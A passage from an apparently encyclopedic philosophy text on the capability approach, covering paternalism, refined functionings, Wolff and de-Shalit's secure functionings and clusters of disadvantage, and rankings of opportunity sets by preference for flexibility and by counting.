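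Arneson can accept this division of labour. His list has no thresholds, so it gives him no reason in principle to ignore small or unusual goods, but in practice he could start with a few things that nearly everyone needs. Fleurbaey, in *Capabilities or functionings?* (2012), similarly thinks that working out how to evaluate more ambitious policies is not a priority while some people are below the minimum. A prioritarian has a separate reason to start with basic needs, because people without food or medical care are usually among the worst off.

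A short list reduces disagreement about what to secure but does not remove it. Nearly everyone values health, but some people value other things more. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may agree that health is good but think obeying God is better. Arneson needs weights for different goods to say whether the transfusion would benefit her, and he doesn't claim to have them.

### Whether imposed goods keep their value

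Another objection is that forcing a good on someone removes its value. A strong version holds that nothing can make a person's life better unless she endorses it, or at least has some positive attitude to it. Arneson rejects this version in "Cracked Foundations of Liberal Equality" (2004), holding that objectively valuable things can improve a person's life even if she has no positive attitude to them.

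Force seems to spoil some goods but not others. Nobody can force two people to be friends, because friendship consists partly in their liking each other. Achievement is similar, since a person carried to the summit has not climbed the mountain. But a boy whose parents make him learn to read can read, even if he resented the lessons, and a vaccine works just as well on someone who objected to it. Arneson can accept the objection for friendship and achievement without accepting it for knowledge or health. Because friendship and achievement are on his list, a government that followed his view would often have to provide opportunities and wait for people to use them.

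He can also accept that resentment is bad for people. A person who hates what an official makes her do enjoys her life less, and enjoyment is also on the list. This makes forcing people harder to justify, but not impossible.

In 1980 Arneson tried to use John Stuart Mill's work to support a complete rejection of paternalism, though on a qualified definition of it. By 1989 he was arguing that a strict ban on paternalism is unfair to people who choose badly. A ban doesn't hurt good choosers, who would do well anyway, but it leaves bad choosers to suffer the results of their decisions. This is a serious objection for anyone who cares about the worst off, because how well people choose depends partly on their upbringing and luck.

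Defenders of respect will reply that overriding an adult because one distrusts her judgement insults her, even if it benefits her. Arneson thinks that if the evidence justifies the belief that she is incompetent in some matter, acting on that belief is never disrespectful in itself. He is right that a belief isn't insulting merely because it is unflattering. Taking the car keys from a friend who has had four drinks doesn't insult him. But the friend is drunk and will probably be grateful in the morning. It is much less clear that someone may override a sober adult who understands the risks and has decided to take them.

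The woman who fasts for political reasons is sober and understands the risks. Feeding her by tube would improve her health, but it would end her protest, which may be among the most important things she ever does. If the protest is likely to succeed, Arneson can easily say that leaving her alone will make her life, and other people's, go better. If it is hopeless and will leave her blind, his view may support feeding her against her will. Someone who favours capabilities out of respect for people's decisions would leave her alone in both cases.

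## Refined functionings, which count how an outcome was reached

Arneson cares about how the fasting woman's life is going, while capability theorists care that she could have eaten. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen suggests including both facts in the description of what she does. He thinks it is mostly right to judge people's living standards by their functionings, but he would "refine" a functioning to include the alternatives the person had. Choosing A when B is available is then a different functioning from doing A when B is unavailable. Sen makes the same proposal in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992).

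### Writing the options into the outcome

In his 1987 lecture on freedom of choice, Sen writes x/S for choosing x from a set of options S. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, write it as a pair, with the achievement first and the options second. If the only possible states are being fed and being unfed, then

fasting = (unfed, {fed, unfed})

starving = (unfed, {unfed})

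The two pairs differ only in their second entries. If someone emptied the woman's larder and closed the shops, she would still eat nothing, but her pair would become the same as the starving man's, because she would no longer be giving up food she could get.

Refining functionings undermines a rule that economists often treat as part of rationality, that someone who picks x from a large set will also pick x from any smaller set that still contains it. Sen says he might read The Times when every newspaper is available, but refuse to read it if the government banned the others. This breaks the rule if "reading The Times" is the same option both times, but not if the options are refined so that reading it under the ban counts as a different option. If options are always refined this way, however, the rule no longer forbids anything, and an observer can't use what people choose from one set to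 predict what they will want from another. For example, if a benefactor removed all the newspapers that nobody was reading, people might stop reading The Times too.

Another way to include freedom is to treat choosing itself as a functioning. The economist Erik Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, suggests adding an entry such as "exercising choice with respect to what one eats" to a person's list of functionings. Sen thinks this differs from refining mostly in notation. But choosing would be an unusual entry because, as Basu and López-Calva point out, it depends on the person's other functionings, and people can't usually choose how much of it to have.

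### Comprehensive outcomes

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that people's preferences can depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. A guest may be glad if her host hands her the last slice of cake, but unwilling to take it herself. She gets the cake either way, so she must care about more than the cake. Sen uses the term "comprehensive outcome" for a result together with the process that led to it.

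A comprehensive outcome can include facts that a refined functioning leaves out, although Schokkaert treats the two as the same idea. Suppose drought destroys one family's crops and soldiers burn another's. Both families are now unfed with no alternative, so both have the same refined functioning, (unfed, {unfed}). Anyone who thinks the soldiers make the second case worse needs a fuller description. Sen says that deliberate violations of freedom may deserve special attention even when people's overall freedom is much the same.

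### Fleurbaey's argument against using sets alone

Fleurbaey argued in "Development, Capabilities, and Freedom" (2002) that refined functionings are a better measure than capability sets alone. People often prefer capabilities because they think capabilities take account of freedom and contain at least as much information as functionings. Fleurbaey questions the claim about information in "Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings" (2006). A capability set shows which lives a person could lead, but not which one they actually lead.

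Suppose we score people's health and friendships out of ten. Rosa could have scores of (9, 9), (6, 6) or (3, 3), and ends up with (3, 3). Tom could have only (6, 6) or (3, 3), and ends up with (6, 6). Rosa is better off if we compare their options, since she has all of Tom's and a better one, but Tom is better off if we compare the lives they end up with. Comparing refined functionings shows both rankings, and that they conflict.

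Someone who compares only capability sets must also treat Rosa as no worse off than a neighbour who had the same options and chose (9, 9). Schokkaert thinks this could be justified only by holding Rosa fully responsible for her choice, which may be very harsh given people's limited ability to make decisions. The same worry leads Fleurbaey to favour second chances. Sen answers that a capability set should include only what a person is actually able to achieve, so if Rosa's upbringing left her unable to make good choices, (9, 9) was never really open to her. That is sometimes true, but if we concluded from every bad choice that the better options were not real, capability sets would contain little more than what people had achieved.

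Fleurbaey's argument about information supports recording both the achievement and the options, but it can't show that both matter. Someone who thinks only options matter can accept a record of both and ignore the achievement.

### Adding the achievement to the choice

A simple formula, which is neither Sen's nor Fleurbaey's, makes it easier to see what remains in dispute. Let u(x) be the worth of what a person achieves and w(S) the worth of the options she had. Then

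V(x, S) = a·u(x) + b·w(S)

where a and b are weights. Say being fed is worth 10 and being unfed is worth 0. Having both options is worth 8, having only the option of being fed is worth 4, and having only the option of being unfed is worth 0. The last two numbers differ because being fed is the better option to have. Sen compares someone who may only walk home with someone who may only hop home on one leg. Neither has a choice, but he thinks a person who much prefers walking has less freedom if she must hop.

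| Person | Refined functioning | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diner who could have fasted | (fed, {fed, unfed}) | 10 | 8 | 18 | 34 |
| The woman who fasts | (unfed, {fed, unfed}) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| A patient whom doctors feed by force | (fed, {fed}) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| The man who starves | (unfed, {unfed}) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When b, the weight on capabilities, is zero, the woman who fasts scores the same as the man who starves. When a, the weight on functionings, is zero, she scores the same as the diner. When both weights are positive, she scores between the starving man and the diner.

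Now suppose doctors feed her by tube, giving her the same pair as the patient. With equal weights her score rises from 8 to 14, but if b is three times a, it falls from 24 to 22. The scores are equal when b is two and a half times a. People who disagree about whether feeding her would make her better off can therefore use the same formula with different weights. They would still agree that she isn't in the same position as the starving man, provided they give options some weight.

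The formula scores only how well off she is, so the weights don't settle whether the doctors may override her decision.

The formula also has trouble with fasting itself. The diner and the woman who fasts have the same options, so the diner scores higher whenever a is positive. But Sen describes a person who prefers fasting to eating, yet would not want to go hungry if she couldn't eat. If we count religious observance as a further achievement, its worth depends on her options, because going without food is a fast only if she could have eaten. We then can't work out the two parts separately and add them. Under Sen's proposal, we can instead value the refined functioning as a whole. But no single pair of weights then fits every functioning, so we have to judge how much choice matters for each one, which may be a great deal for worship and very little for avoiding malaria.

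General rules for valuing pairs can also have odd results. Basu and López-Calva describe a theorem by the economists Kotaro Suzumura and Yongsheng Xu (1999), who start from three conditions:

- Adding the same new option to both sets, without changing what anyone chooses, never changes which of two pairs is better.
- Choosing x when the only alternative is y is as good as choosing x when the only alternative is z.
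- For any x, choosing it from all the possible options is better than choosing it from some smaller set.

Suzumura and Xu prove that anyone who accepts all three must value options by counting them. If two people choose the same thing, the one who had more options is better off, whatever the options were. For example, the woman's fast would become more valuable each time the local shop stocked another brand of biscuit.

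Basu and López-Calva doubt the second condition, because she could like the alternative to x more or less than x. They also ask what it means to choose x when something better is available. If someone else forces x on her, she hasn't chosen it. They suggest considering only pairs in which a person picks something she likes at least as much as every alternative. This would avoid the problem but exclude people who choose badly, who are an important reason for looking at achievements as well as options.

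### Whether anything is counted twice

One objection to refined functionings is that they invite double counting. The pair for fasting already includes the fact that the woman could have eaten. An evaluator who values the pair as a whole and then adds a separate score for her capability set counts that fact twice. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen allows that we can still ask which refined functionings were open to her, but notes that their descriptions already take her alternatives into account. His 1987 lecture suggests avoiding the mistake by valuing a capability set only by the refined functioning that the person chooses from it.

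The formula counts food twice, although it avoids doing the same with freedom by adding the worth of options only once. With equal weights, the patient scores 14 points more than the starving man, even though neither has any choice. Ten of those points are for being fed, and four are for having the option of being fed.

We could remove the extra four points by giving every one-option set a worth of zero. Then w(S) would measure only what having a choice adds. Tube-feeding the woman who fasts would lower her score whenever b is more than 1.25 times a, instead of 2.5 times.

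But the formula would no longer include the capability view as a special case. With a at zero, the patient and the starving man would both score zero, although a capability theorist thinks it matters whether the one life open to someone includes food. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether having food within reach has value beyond the value of eating it. If it does, counting both is not a mistake.

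### How much an evaluator needs to know

A complete refined functioning requires more information than either a functioning or a capability set, because it includes both. A full capability set is already very large, since it covers every life the person could have led. For the woman who fasts, it includes lives in which she ate soup, stayed with her sister or trained as a nurse.

Schokkaert still thinks refined functionings are more practical than capability sets, because we can often describe the alternatives roughly. To tell fasting from starving, we need to know whether the person had food, but not what else she could have done with her day.

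Rough descriptions can mislead when options conflict. A single parent might be able to take a job or care for her children well, but not both. If she stays at home, we might describe her as (not employed, {employed, not employed}) and her children as (well cared for, {well cared for, neglected}). Both descriptions are accurate, but they make her unemployment look as freely chosen as a fast because they omit that taking the job would have meant neglecting her children. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator has to know which of her options can be combined, and this is much of what makes a capability set hard to describe.

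Fleurbaey would avoid describing capability sets as far as possible. According to Schokkaert, he argues that functionings can capture every relevant aspect of freedom. For example, speaking freely, travelling and taking part in politics are things people do. To judge whether people are free from avoidable disease, we can look at how healthy they are, whether they can get medical care, and what public health policy has done about their surroundings. This replaces the problem of valuing sets with that of finding out how people come to live as they do. Schokkaert considers this more promising, but he thinks economists will need better models of how people choose.

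### Options that depend on other people

When a family can afford university for only one child, each child's options depend on other people's choices. Basu raised this general problem in a 1987 review of Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities*.

The problem arises even in a simple market. Suppose Ann has ten loaves of bread, Ben has ten bottles of milk, and they trade one for one until each has five of both. Ann could also afford eight loaves and two bottles, so on the standard textbook view she could have chosen them. But if Ben still wants five loaves, only five are left for her. Schokkaert notes that this is less of a problem in a large market, where one shopper hardly affects prices, but Basu's point still applies wherever people's choices affect one another's results.

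Basu and López-Calva compare a party and a train. The party has a hundred guests and ten chairs, but most people prefer to stand and talk, so one chair stays empty all evening. The train has a hundred passengers and ten seats, and one seat stays empty because everyone is too polite to take it. Although people behave the same way in both places, every guest seems free to sit, but the passengers don't all seem free to. Basu and López-Calva think this is because nobody at the party wants the empty chair, while many passengers would like the seat. So a person's freedom can depend on what other people want. If the guests' feet began to hurt, they would no longer all be free to sit, even with the same number of chairs.

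Schokkaert thinks refined functionings may cope better with this problem than capability sets do, because they don't require a complete list of options. This holds for the woman who fasts, since the food in her house is there whatever her neighbours do, but it holds less well in a shortage. Suppose a hundred families each have enough money for a sack of rice, and the only shop has ten sacks. Any one family could eat if it got there early. An official who checked the families one at a time might therefore describe each of the ninety left hungry as (unfed, {fed, unfed}), as if they had all chosen to fast. He could avoid this mistake by asking whether there was enough rice for every family that wanted a sack.

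Basu and López-Calva conclude that, for now, the problem may force us to evaluate societies by achieved functionings. Doing so would correctly count the ninety families as hungry, but it would also count the woman who fasts as hungry.

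## Secure functionings, and how advantages and disadvantages spread

In the rice shortage, ten of the hundred families reached the shop in time. A survey that evening would find all ten equally well nourished. Suppose one has a steady wage and relatives with food to spare, while another got its rice only because a bus came early. The second family is just as well fed, but it has good reason to worry about next month.

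In *Disadvantage*, the political philosophers Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) argue that this kind of insecurity is a disadvantage in itself, even for people who never lose what they have. In their view, governments owe people genuine opportunities for secure functionings, which people can expect to keep without exceptional risk to these or other functionings. They start from Nussbaum's list and revise the capability approach by replacing "capability" with "genuine opportunity" and "functioning" with "secure functioning".

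### What makes an opportunity genuine

Wolff and de-Shalit doubt that the example of fasting justifies moving from functionings to capabilities. Few rich people fast until they endanger their health, and governments hardly need a new theory to decide against sending them food vouchers. Governments more often have to decide what to do about people who turn down paid work or live unhealthily, and the word "capability" is too vague to help with those decisions.

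In three imaginary countries, everyone can acquire land. In the first, people sign a register and receive a plot. In the second, they have to do long, exhausting work on a plot before it becomes theirs. In the third, they have to buy it, which takes most workers many years of saving. People in all three countries have the capability to own land, in some sense, but most of us would prefer some of these arrangements to others. To judge an opportunity, we need to know what a person has to do to use it, and what she would lose or risk by doing so.

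Even a government that aims at functionings mostly has to provide opportunities, because it can't guarantee that people will achieve those functionings. Some children, for example, leave compulsory schooling unable to read. But a government can make the opportunities it provides easy or hard to use.

Wolff and de-Shalit call an opportunity genuine when it is reasonable to expect the person to take it, given the effects on her other functionings. They describe a single mother with no savings who turns down a badly paid full-time job some distance from home because she wants to take her young children to school and look after them in the holidays. The job would pay for rent and food, so she has a formal opportunity to secure both. But taking it would risk her ability to care for her children, her emotional well-being and possibly her health. They conclude that the opportunity isn't genuine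 and there is a strong case for supporting her.

What counts as reasonable depends on how much she would lose, how well off she already is, how much her refusal would burden other people, and whether she has special obligations or excuses. A risk that is too much to ask of her might be fair to ask of someone with plenty of money. Wolff and de-Shalit leave the details to democratic politics. They want general rules, because officials who judged every case on its merits would be intrusive and inconsistent.

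Capability theorists already consider some of what people risk by using an opportunity, since they deny that a woman can vote if she risks violence at the polling station. Wolff and de-Shalit improve on this by making what people would risk or lose the main question, and by counting harms much less serious than violence. "Reasonable" can fairly be called as vague as "capability" was, but an official can find out what the job would do to the mother's life, even if people then disagree about whether she should take it.

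Although Wolff and de-Shalit use the word "opportunity", they think help should usually depend on how people are actually doing. Suppose two equally poor people have the same prospects and both receive income support. One makes great sacrifices and now earns a good wage. Nobody would keep paying her income support on the grounds that her opportunities were as bad as the other person's. The exception is that someone who unreasonably declines a genuine opportunity may have a weaker claim to help.

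### Risk as a disadvantage

In the Sundarban forest of Bangladesh and West Bengal, very poor people make a living by collecting wild honey, and tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. Sen also tells the story of Kader Mia, a Muslim labourer who went to look for work in a Hindu neighbourhood of Dhaka during a period of violence because his family had nothing to eat. Hindu attackers fatally stabbed him. Wolff and de-Shalit point out that, apart from these dangers, little distinguishes these people from hundreds of millions of others who are poor. Their special disadvantage is that they have to risk death to feed their families.

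Wolff and de-Shalit sort such dangers into three kinds:

- **Risk to one functioning.** A day labourer may have no work tomorrow.
- **Cross-category risk.** If he loses his wages, his family may also go hungry.
- **Inverse cross-category risk.** To protect one functioning, he endangers another, as the honey gatherers do when they risk their lives for food.

Inverse cross-category risk is easy to miss because the functioning that people protect may look fine. According to a report that Wolff and de-Shalit cite, one in five Israeli families could not guarantee their children proper nutrition during an economic crisis in 2002 and 2003. To pay for food, 24 per cent of families gave up other basics, such as medical supplies or a continuous electricity supply, so a survey of hunger alone would have counted some of these families as successes.

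A risk can do harm even if the feared event never happens. A tenant who may face eviction at any time loses sleep over it. She may take a second job to build up savings, which leaves her less time with her family, or put off having children until she knows where she will live. Some people face so much uncertainty that they stop planning, even for things they could control. During the 1995 Chicago heat wave, which killed 739 people, many residents of high-crime areas stayed indoors with their windows shut because they feared attack, and some of them died as a result.

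Defenders of capability sets can reply that Sen's notation already covers the honey gatherers. If each person's list of functionings includes safety, a gatherer's capability set contains (fed, in danger) and (hungry, safe), but not (fed, safe). He then faces the same kind of choice as the single parent who can earn a living or care for her children well, but not both. This reply works well for inverse cross-category risk but less well for the day labourer, because a list of what he achieves today doesn't show how long those achievements will last. To show that, the entries would also have to describe his prospects.

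### Combining level and security

A simple calculation shows how security can reverse a ranking. Suppose we score how well people are housed, and score losing one's home as 0. Ada is at level 10, but she has only a 0.6 chance of keeping her home through the year. Bert is at level 7, with a 0.95 chance of keeping his. Multiplying each level by its probability gives their expected values:

Ada: 10 × 0.6 = 6

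Bert: 7 × 0.95 = 6.65

Ada is better off now, but Bert has the higher expected value, and the gap widens over time. If the chances are the same every year and nobody who loses a home gets another, Ada's chance of still being housed after five years is about 8 per cent and Bert's is about 77 per cent.

The one-year result also depends on how badly off people are after losing their homes. If the council guarantees everyone who loses a home a decent room, worth 3, then Ada's expected value is 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 and Bert's is 6.65 + 0.05 × 3 = 6.8. Ada is ahead again, although her chance of losing her home hasn't changed. A government can therefore help people in her position either by making evictions rarer or by making them less disastrous.

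Wolff and de-Shalit reject expected values as a measure of disadvantage. They say we seldom know the probabilities, and that multiplying them by the levels loses information. Someone certain to stay at level 6 would have the same expected value as Ada without the guaranteed room, but that person could plan her life and worry less. Wolff and de-Shalit would instead draw a bar for each functioning, whose height shows the person's level and whose width shows how secure it is. A casual labourer would have a thin bar for employment and a tenured professor a very wide one.

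The bars don't settle whether Ada or Bert is better off, which Wolff and de-Shalit think is right at that stage. But a council with money to help only one of them still has to decide how much weight to give security. It can't give security absolute priority. If it could either raise Bert's chance of keeping his home from 0.95 to 0.99 or raise his level from 7 to 9, most people in his position would probably choose the better home.

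The bars are also relative. Their height compares a person's level with other people's in her society, and their width compares her risk with the average. If a flood made everyone's home equally unsafe, every bar would keep its width, although everyone would be worse off. Wolff and de-Shalit acknowledge that shared dangers are serious, but they concentrate on exceptional risks because they want to identify who is disadvantaged. To judge whether a whole society was doing well, someone would have to record the risks themselves.

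### Secure functionings or secure capabilities

Nussbaum adopted the idea of security in *Creating Capabilities* but called it "capability security", as Wolff and de-Shalit note in a reply to her. The name makes little difference in the case of the woman who fasts. If she has a full larder and a reliable income, she has both a secure capability to be nourished and a genuine opportunity for secure nourishment. A prisoner who is certain to get three meals a day also has secure nourishment, but he can't choose what or when to eat. If secure functionings were all that mattered, there would be nothing wrong with his meals.

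It is harder to say how secure a capability has to be. We can call a capability robust if a person would keep it through a range of changes, such as an illness, a drought or a new government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes capabilities as freedoms "cleared of any potential obstacles". Taken literally, this would mean that nobody has any capabilities, because a war or an illness could stop anyone from doing anything. So we have to specify which changes a capability should survive. If we choose them by how likely they are, the permission of a reliably kind landlord would count as no less secure than a legal right. Many people object to depending on someone's goodwill even when it never fails.

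In a paper on disability, Wolff traces people's opportunities to their internal resources, such as talents, their external resources, such as money, and the social and material structure around them. Changing any of these can make an opportunity more robust. A tenant who fears eviction could learn an in-demand trade or build up savings, but a law against arbitrary eviction would protect her without requiring her to do either.

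### The interviews in Britain and Israel

Wolff and de-Shalit worried that philosophers have little experience of disadvantage and might favour intellectual goods, so they tested Nussbaum's list in 98 long interviews in Britain and Israel, 38 at first and another 60 later. Many interviewees worked with disadvantaged people, such as social workers, doctors or lawyers. Slightly fewer were disadvantaged themselves, and a few had belonged to both groups.

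The interviewers first asked an open question about which functionings matter most, then presented a card with fourteen categories and asked for comments. Ten categories were Nussbaum's, and three were Wolff and de-Shalit's own additions: doing good to others, being able to live within the law, and understanding the law. The last, complete independence from other people's help, was a decoy to check whether people were just being agreeable. Only a very small minority endorsed it, and nobody accepted the whole card without criticism.

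Interviewees enthusiastically supported doing good to others as a functioning, though a few thought a good life could do without it. One explained that being human means giving as well as receiving. Interviewees disagreed more about living within the law. Two lawyers rejected it because many people who break the law live well, but a former prisoner who had also been poor recalled how excited he was when he first paid his fare on the London Underground. Most interviewees thought relations with other species unimportant, though a man who had been homeless said that caring for a dog teaches homeless people responsibility. Because of the interviews, Wolff and de-Shalit also added a functioning that was not on the card, being able to communicate, which includes speaking the local language.

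Asked for the three most important categories, interviewees mostly chose from six: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation with other people, control over one's environment, and the use of the senses, imagination and thought. Wolff and de-Shalit claim no statistical significance for this result. They chose people for their experience rather than at random, so the interviews can't show what the public thinks. The interviews are better evidence that a philosopher's list can leave out things that people living with disadvantage notice at once.

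### Clusters and their causes

Disadvantages cluster when the same people do badly in several functionings. This matters to a government that wants to give priority to the worst off, because it has to identify them even though people disagree about how to weigh health against friendship or education. Suppose the government divides the population into fifty groups and ranks them under twenty sets of weights. If the same ten groups come near the bottom almost every time, it can start with them without settling which weights are right. But no group is clearly the worst off if the bottom groups change with every set of weights.

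Wolff and de-Shalit make this second result their goal. They think a society has moved a long way towards equality when nobody can say who is worst off overall. They recognise that some ways of breaking up clusters of disadvantage are undesirable. For example, making rich people ill would weaken the link between poverty and bad health, but it would benefit nobody.

To break up a cluster of disadvantages effectively, a government has to know what causes it. A corrosive disadvantage is a lack in one functioning that tends to cause lacks in others. A fertile functioning is one that, when achieved, tends to lead to others. In their reply to Nussbaum, Wolff and de-Shalit give drug addiction, homelessness and possibly uncontrollable debt as examples of corrosive disadvantages. They suggest that having supportive friends and, based on newer research, self-control may be fertile functionings.

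Corrosive disadvantages and fertile functionings are not simply opposites. Living in constant fear of assault damages most of a person's life, but once she is safe, extra safety may not help her further. A sense of humour can help someone in many ways, yet people often manage well without one. Removing the cause of a problem also may not solve it. A teenager who turned to drugs because his parents abused him may still be addicted after the abuse stops.

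Income may be another example. The sociologist Susan Mayer found that poor children have worse health than rich ones and do worse at school and later at work. But she argues that once a family can meet its children's basic material needs, extra money alone makes little difference, and the parents' characteristics matter more. If she is right, low income could be corrosive without high income being fertile.

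Which policy is best can depend on whether causal claims like these are true. Suppose a council can spend the same amount on physiotherapy, which would add 5 points to an old man's health, or on a lunch club, which would add 3 points to his friendships. If having friends would also add 2 points to his health and 2 to his nourishment, the club is worth 7 points and the council should pay for it. If friendship goes with health and nourishment only because healthy, well-fed people go out more, the club is worth 3 points and the council should pay for the physiotherapy.

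The fertility of a functioning can't alone decide who gets help. Relieving a dying woman's pain may bring her no further functionings, but she may still have a stronger claim than a young man whose training course would improve every part of his life. Wolff and de-Shalit recommend looking for fertile functionings partly because doing so makes policy efficient, and efficiency is only one of the things a government owes people who are badly off.

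### The evidence that disadvantages spread

Wolff and de-Shalit collect studies by other researchers in which disadvantages go together. Most of the differences are large, but each has more than one possible explanation:

| People compared | Finding | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with insecure and secure jobs | Insecure workers are 2.5 times as likely to have poor mental health and 1.25 times as likely to be ill | People in poor health may find it harder to get secure jobs |
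| White Americans with low and high social integration | The death rate, adjusted for age, is twice as high among the less integrated | Illness can keep people away from their friends |
| Israelis with up to 4 and with 16 or more years of education, in 2002 | Unemployment was 14.3 per cent against 4.5 per cent | Growing up poor may reduce both schooling and job prospects |

Following people over time can rule out some of these explanations. In an Israeli study of people who were seventy in 1990, 61 per cent of those who had felt lonely at the start had died by 2002, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Their deaths didn't cause their loneliness, but some of them may have been lonely in 1990 because they were already ill. To show that loneliness shortens lives, the study would have to compare people who were equally healthy at the start. Tania Burchardt also followed a group of people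 for several years and found that being poor or out of work raised the risk of later developing a long-term health problem or impairment. Her result matters because most people assume that disability leads to poverty and not the other way round.

Orit Nuttman-Shwartz and Rachel Dekel interviewed about 180 people in an Israeli town and a kibbutz under rocket fire. Some residents became depressed, while others felt that the experience had made them stronger. The only variable that predicted how residents responded was how attached they had felt to their community. This supports the idea that affiliation is fertile. But the people who coped well also described their attachment in stronger terms afterwards, so coping may have increased their attachment or changed how they remembered it.

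The sociologist Eric Klinenberg's study of the Chicago heat wave gives better evidence of cause, because it compares equally poor neighbourhoods and shows how friends and neighbours could save a life. More than a fifth of the victims died alone. More people survived in neighbourhoods where residents lived with others or had regular visitors, and could go to air-conditioned cafes and shops. These neighbourhoods may have differed in other ways, but it is easy to see how a visitor could notice that someone was ill and take her somewhere cool.

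Even good evidence of this kind doesn't show that a new lunch club would save lives. A council with too few places could test this by drawing lots among the lonely people who want to join, then comparing the health of those who got a place with that of those who didn't. Large groups chosen by lot would be similar at the start, so a lasting difference between them would probably be due to the club.

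Wolff and de-Shalit acknowledge that such questions are difficult, noting that researchers disagree even about whether a mother's job slightly harms her children's education or helps it. They regard their survey as a pilot project, and they are more confident that disadvantages cluster than about which ones cause the others.

### How much risk people may choose to run

Wolff and de-Shalit count a risk as a disadvantage only when someone has to run it because she has no reasonable alternative. People also take risks when they fall in love, have children or climb mountains, and a life without risk would be a poor one. By this test, a scaffolder who turns down a safe job with decent pay because he prefers the danger and the higher wage is not disadvantaged. He has a genuine opportunity for secure functionings, even though he doesn't use it.

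A government that aimed at secure functionings themselves would have a reason to keep a scaffolder off the scaffolding. Wolff and de-Shalit's view avoids this paternalism because it aims at the opportunity for secure functionings. This makes their view closer to the capability approach than its name suggests, since both would leave the scaffolder to decide for himself.

The test depends on what alternatives a person has, not on how she feels about the danger, so it is useful when people have grown used to the danger. A honey gatherer may say that he is proud of his work and doesn't think about tigers, but he is still disadvantaged if he has no other way to feed his family. If he keeps going into the forest after someone offers him a safe job that pays as well and suits him, that is better evidence that he has chosen the risk.

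The hardest cases are those in which one person accepts a risk that another bears. Wolff and de-Shalit describe Bedouin families in the Negev desert who lived beside an open gorge carrying sewage and chemical waste, which contaminated their wells. To avoid the waste, the children had to go to school along a busy, dangerous road. The families did not want to leave a place that was part of their identity, and they had no affordable place to go. The parents accepted the danger to keep their homes, but the children had no say. An official who asked only whether the parents were entitled to make that decision might miss that clean water and a safe way across the road would have let the families stay without putting the children at risk.

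## Whether options that go unused have value

Clean water and a safe road would help the Bedouin families because the families would use them. The value of an option to someone who never takes it up is harder to determine. Arneson's example of a library that nobody would enter suggests that an unused option is worth nothing, while many capability theorists think it is worth something. Economists have approached the disagreement by looking for rules that rank whole sets of options.

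### Valuing a set by its best option

Sen uses the term "elementary evaluation" for the rule that a set of options is worth exactly as much as one of its members. Usually this is the best member, because economists assume that people choose the best thing they can get. If u(x) is the worth of option x to a person, then her set S is worth

V(S) = max u(x), for x in S

where "max" means the highest value. Another version uses the option she actually chooses. The two versions agree about people who choose well and disagree about people like Rosa, who could have had excellent health and friendships but ended up with poor ones.

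Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, points out that ranking sets of options by their best option has a property he calls composition. If one set is at least as good as each of two others, it is at least as good as those two combined. Say a café serves a better lunch than either of the two cafés across the road. If those two merge and keep both menus, a customer who knows what she likes still does best at the first café, because the merger hasn't produced a better dish. By the same reasoning, she loses nothing if the first café starts serving only her favourite dish.

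### Keeping options open

Someone who doesn't yet know what she will want has a reason to prefer having more options. David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one from it later. Foster illustrates the idea with Jill, a new graduate who isn't sure whether she will prefer civil engineering or teaching.

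Jill has one of two tastes, each equally likely. With the first, engineering (a) is worth 10 to her and teaching (b) is worth 4. With the second, engineering is worth 2 and teaching is worth 9. She will know which taste she has before she chooses.

| Jill's options | If she prefers engineering | If she prefers teaching | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| {b} | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| {a, b} | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

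In general, we find the best option under each taste, multiply its worth by the probability of that taste, and add up the results:

V(S) = Σ pₜ · max uₜ(x), for x in S

where pₜ is the probability of taste t and uₜ(x) is the worth of x under it. Having both careers open is better than having either alone, so composition fails.

This calculation assigns no value to freedom itself. Adding teaching to a set that contained only engineering raises the set's value by 3.5, because there is an even chance that Jill will prefer teaching, in which case it will be worth 7 more than engineering. If she becomes an engineer, she will never use the option to teach, but it was still worth having beforehand, just as fire insurance is worth buying even for a house that never burns down.

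Kreps also proved a result in the other direction. It applies to someone who can consistently rank all the sets of options she might face, and who never ranks a set below a smaller set inside it. It also requires that if adding certain options to a set gains her nothing, adding them to a larger set that contains it gains her nothing either. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as though she were unsure of her future tastes and were adding up the value of the best option under each. So giving something up to keep options open doesn't show that people value freedom for itself, because uncertainty about their tastes would explain the same behaviour.

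It is also hard to infer from such choices which tastes people have in mind, because many collections of tastes can fit the same ranking in Kreps's model. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) obtains an essentially unique collection by considering a richer range of choices, in which people rank sets of lotteries. People can also value flexibility without being able to list what might change their minds. In Nehring's (1999) model, a preference for flexibility can reflect a general expectation that something unforeseen will happen.

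Suppose a third career, accountancy, would be worth 7 to Jill under either taste. On its own, it is a better prospect than either engineering or teaching. But adding it to the set leaves the set's value at 9.5, because once Jill knew her taste, she would always prefer one of the other two careers. On Kreps's reasoning, then, an option has value if a person might have needed it, even if she never uses it, but not if she would decline it whatever happened.

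A benefactor with perfect foresight could give Jill the career she will prefer, and the average would still be 9.5. So the model gives a reason to leave both careers open only when nobody knows which she will prefer, and Arneson can accept that reason.

Foster's "effective freedom" ranking doesn't require the probabilities. It treats one set as offering at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every taste the person might have. So having both careers open offers more freedom than having only one. But the ranking can't compare a set containing only engineering with one containing only teaching, because each is better under one taste.

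### The counting theorem

Freedom might still have a value that doesn't depend on what people want now or later. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank sets by the freedom they offer, leaving aside how useful it is. Unlike the later theorem by Suzumura and Xu, theirs takes no account of what the person chooses. It rests on three conditions:

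- All sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
- Having two options offers more freedom than having just one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which offers more freedom.

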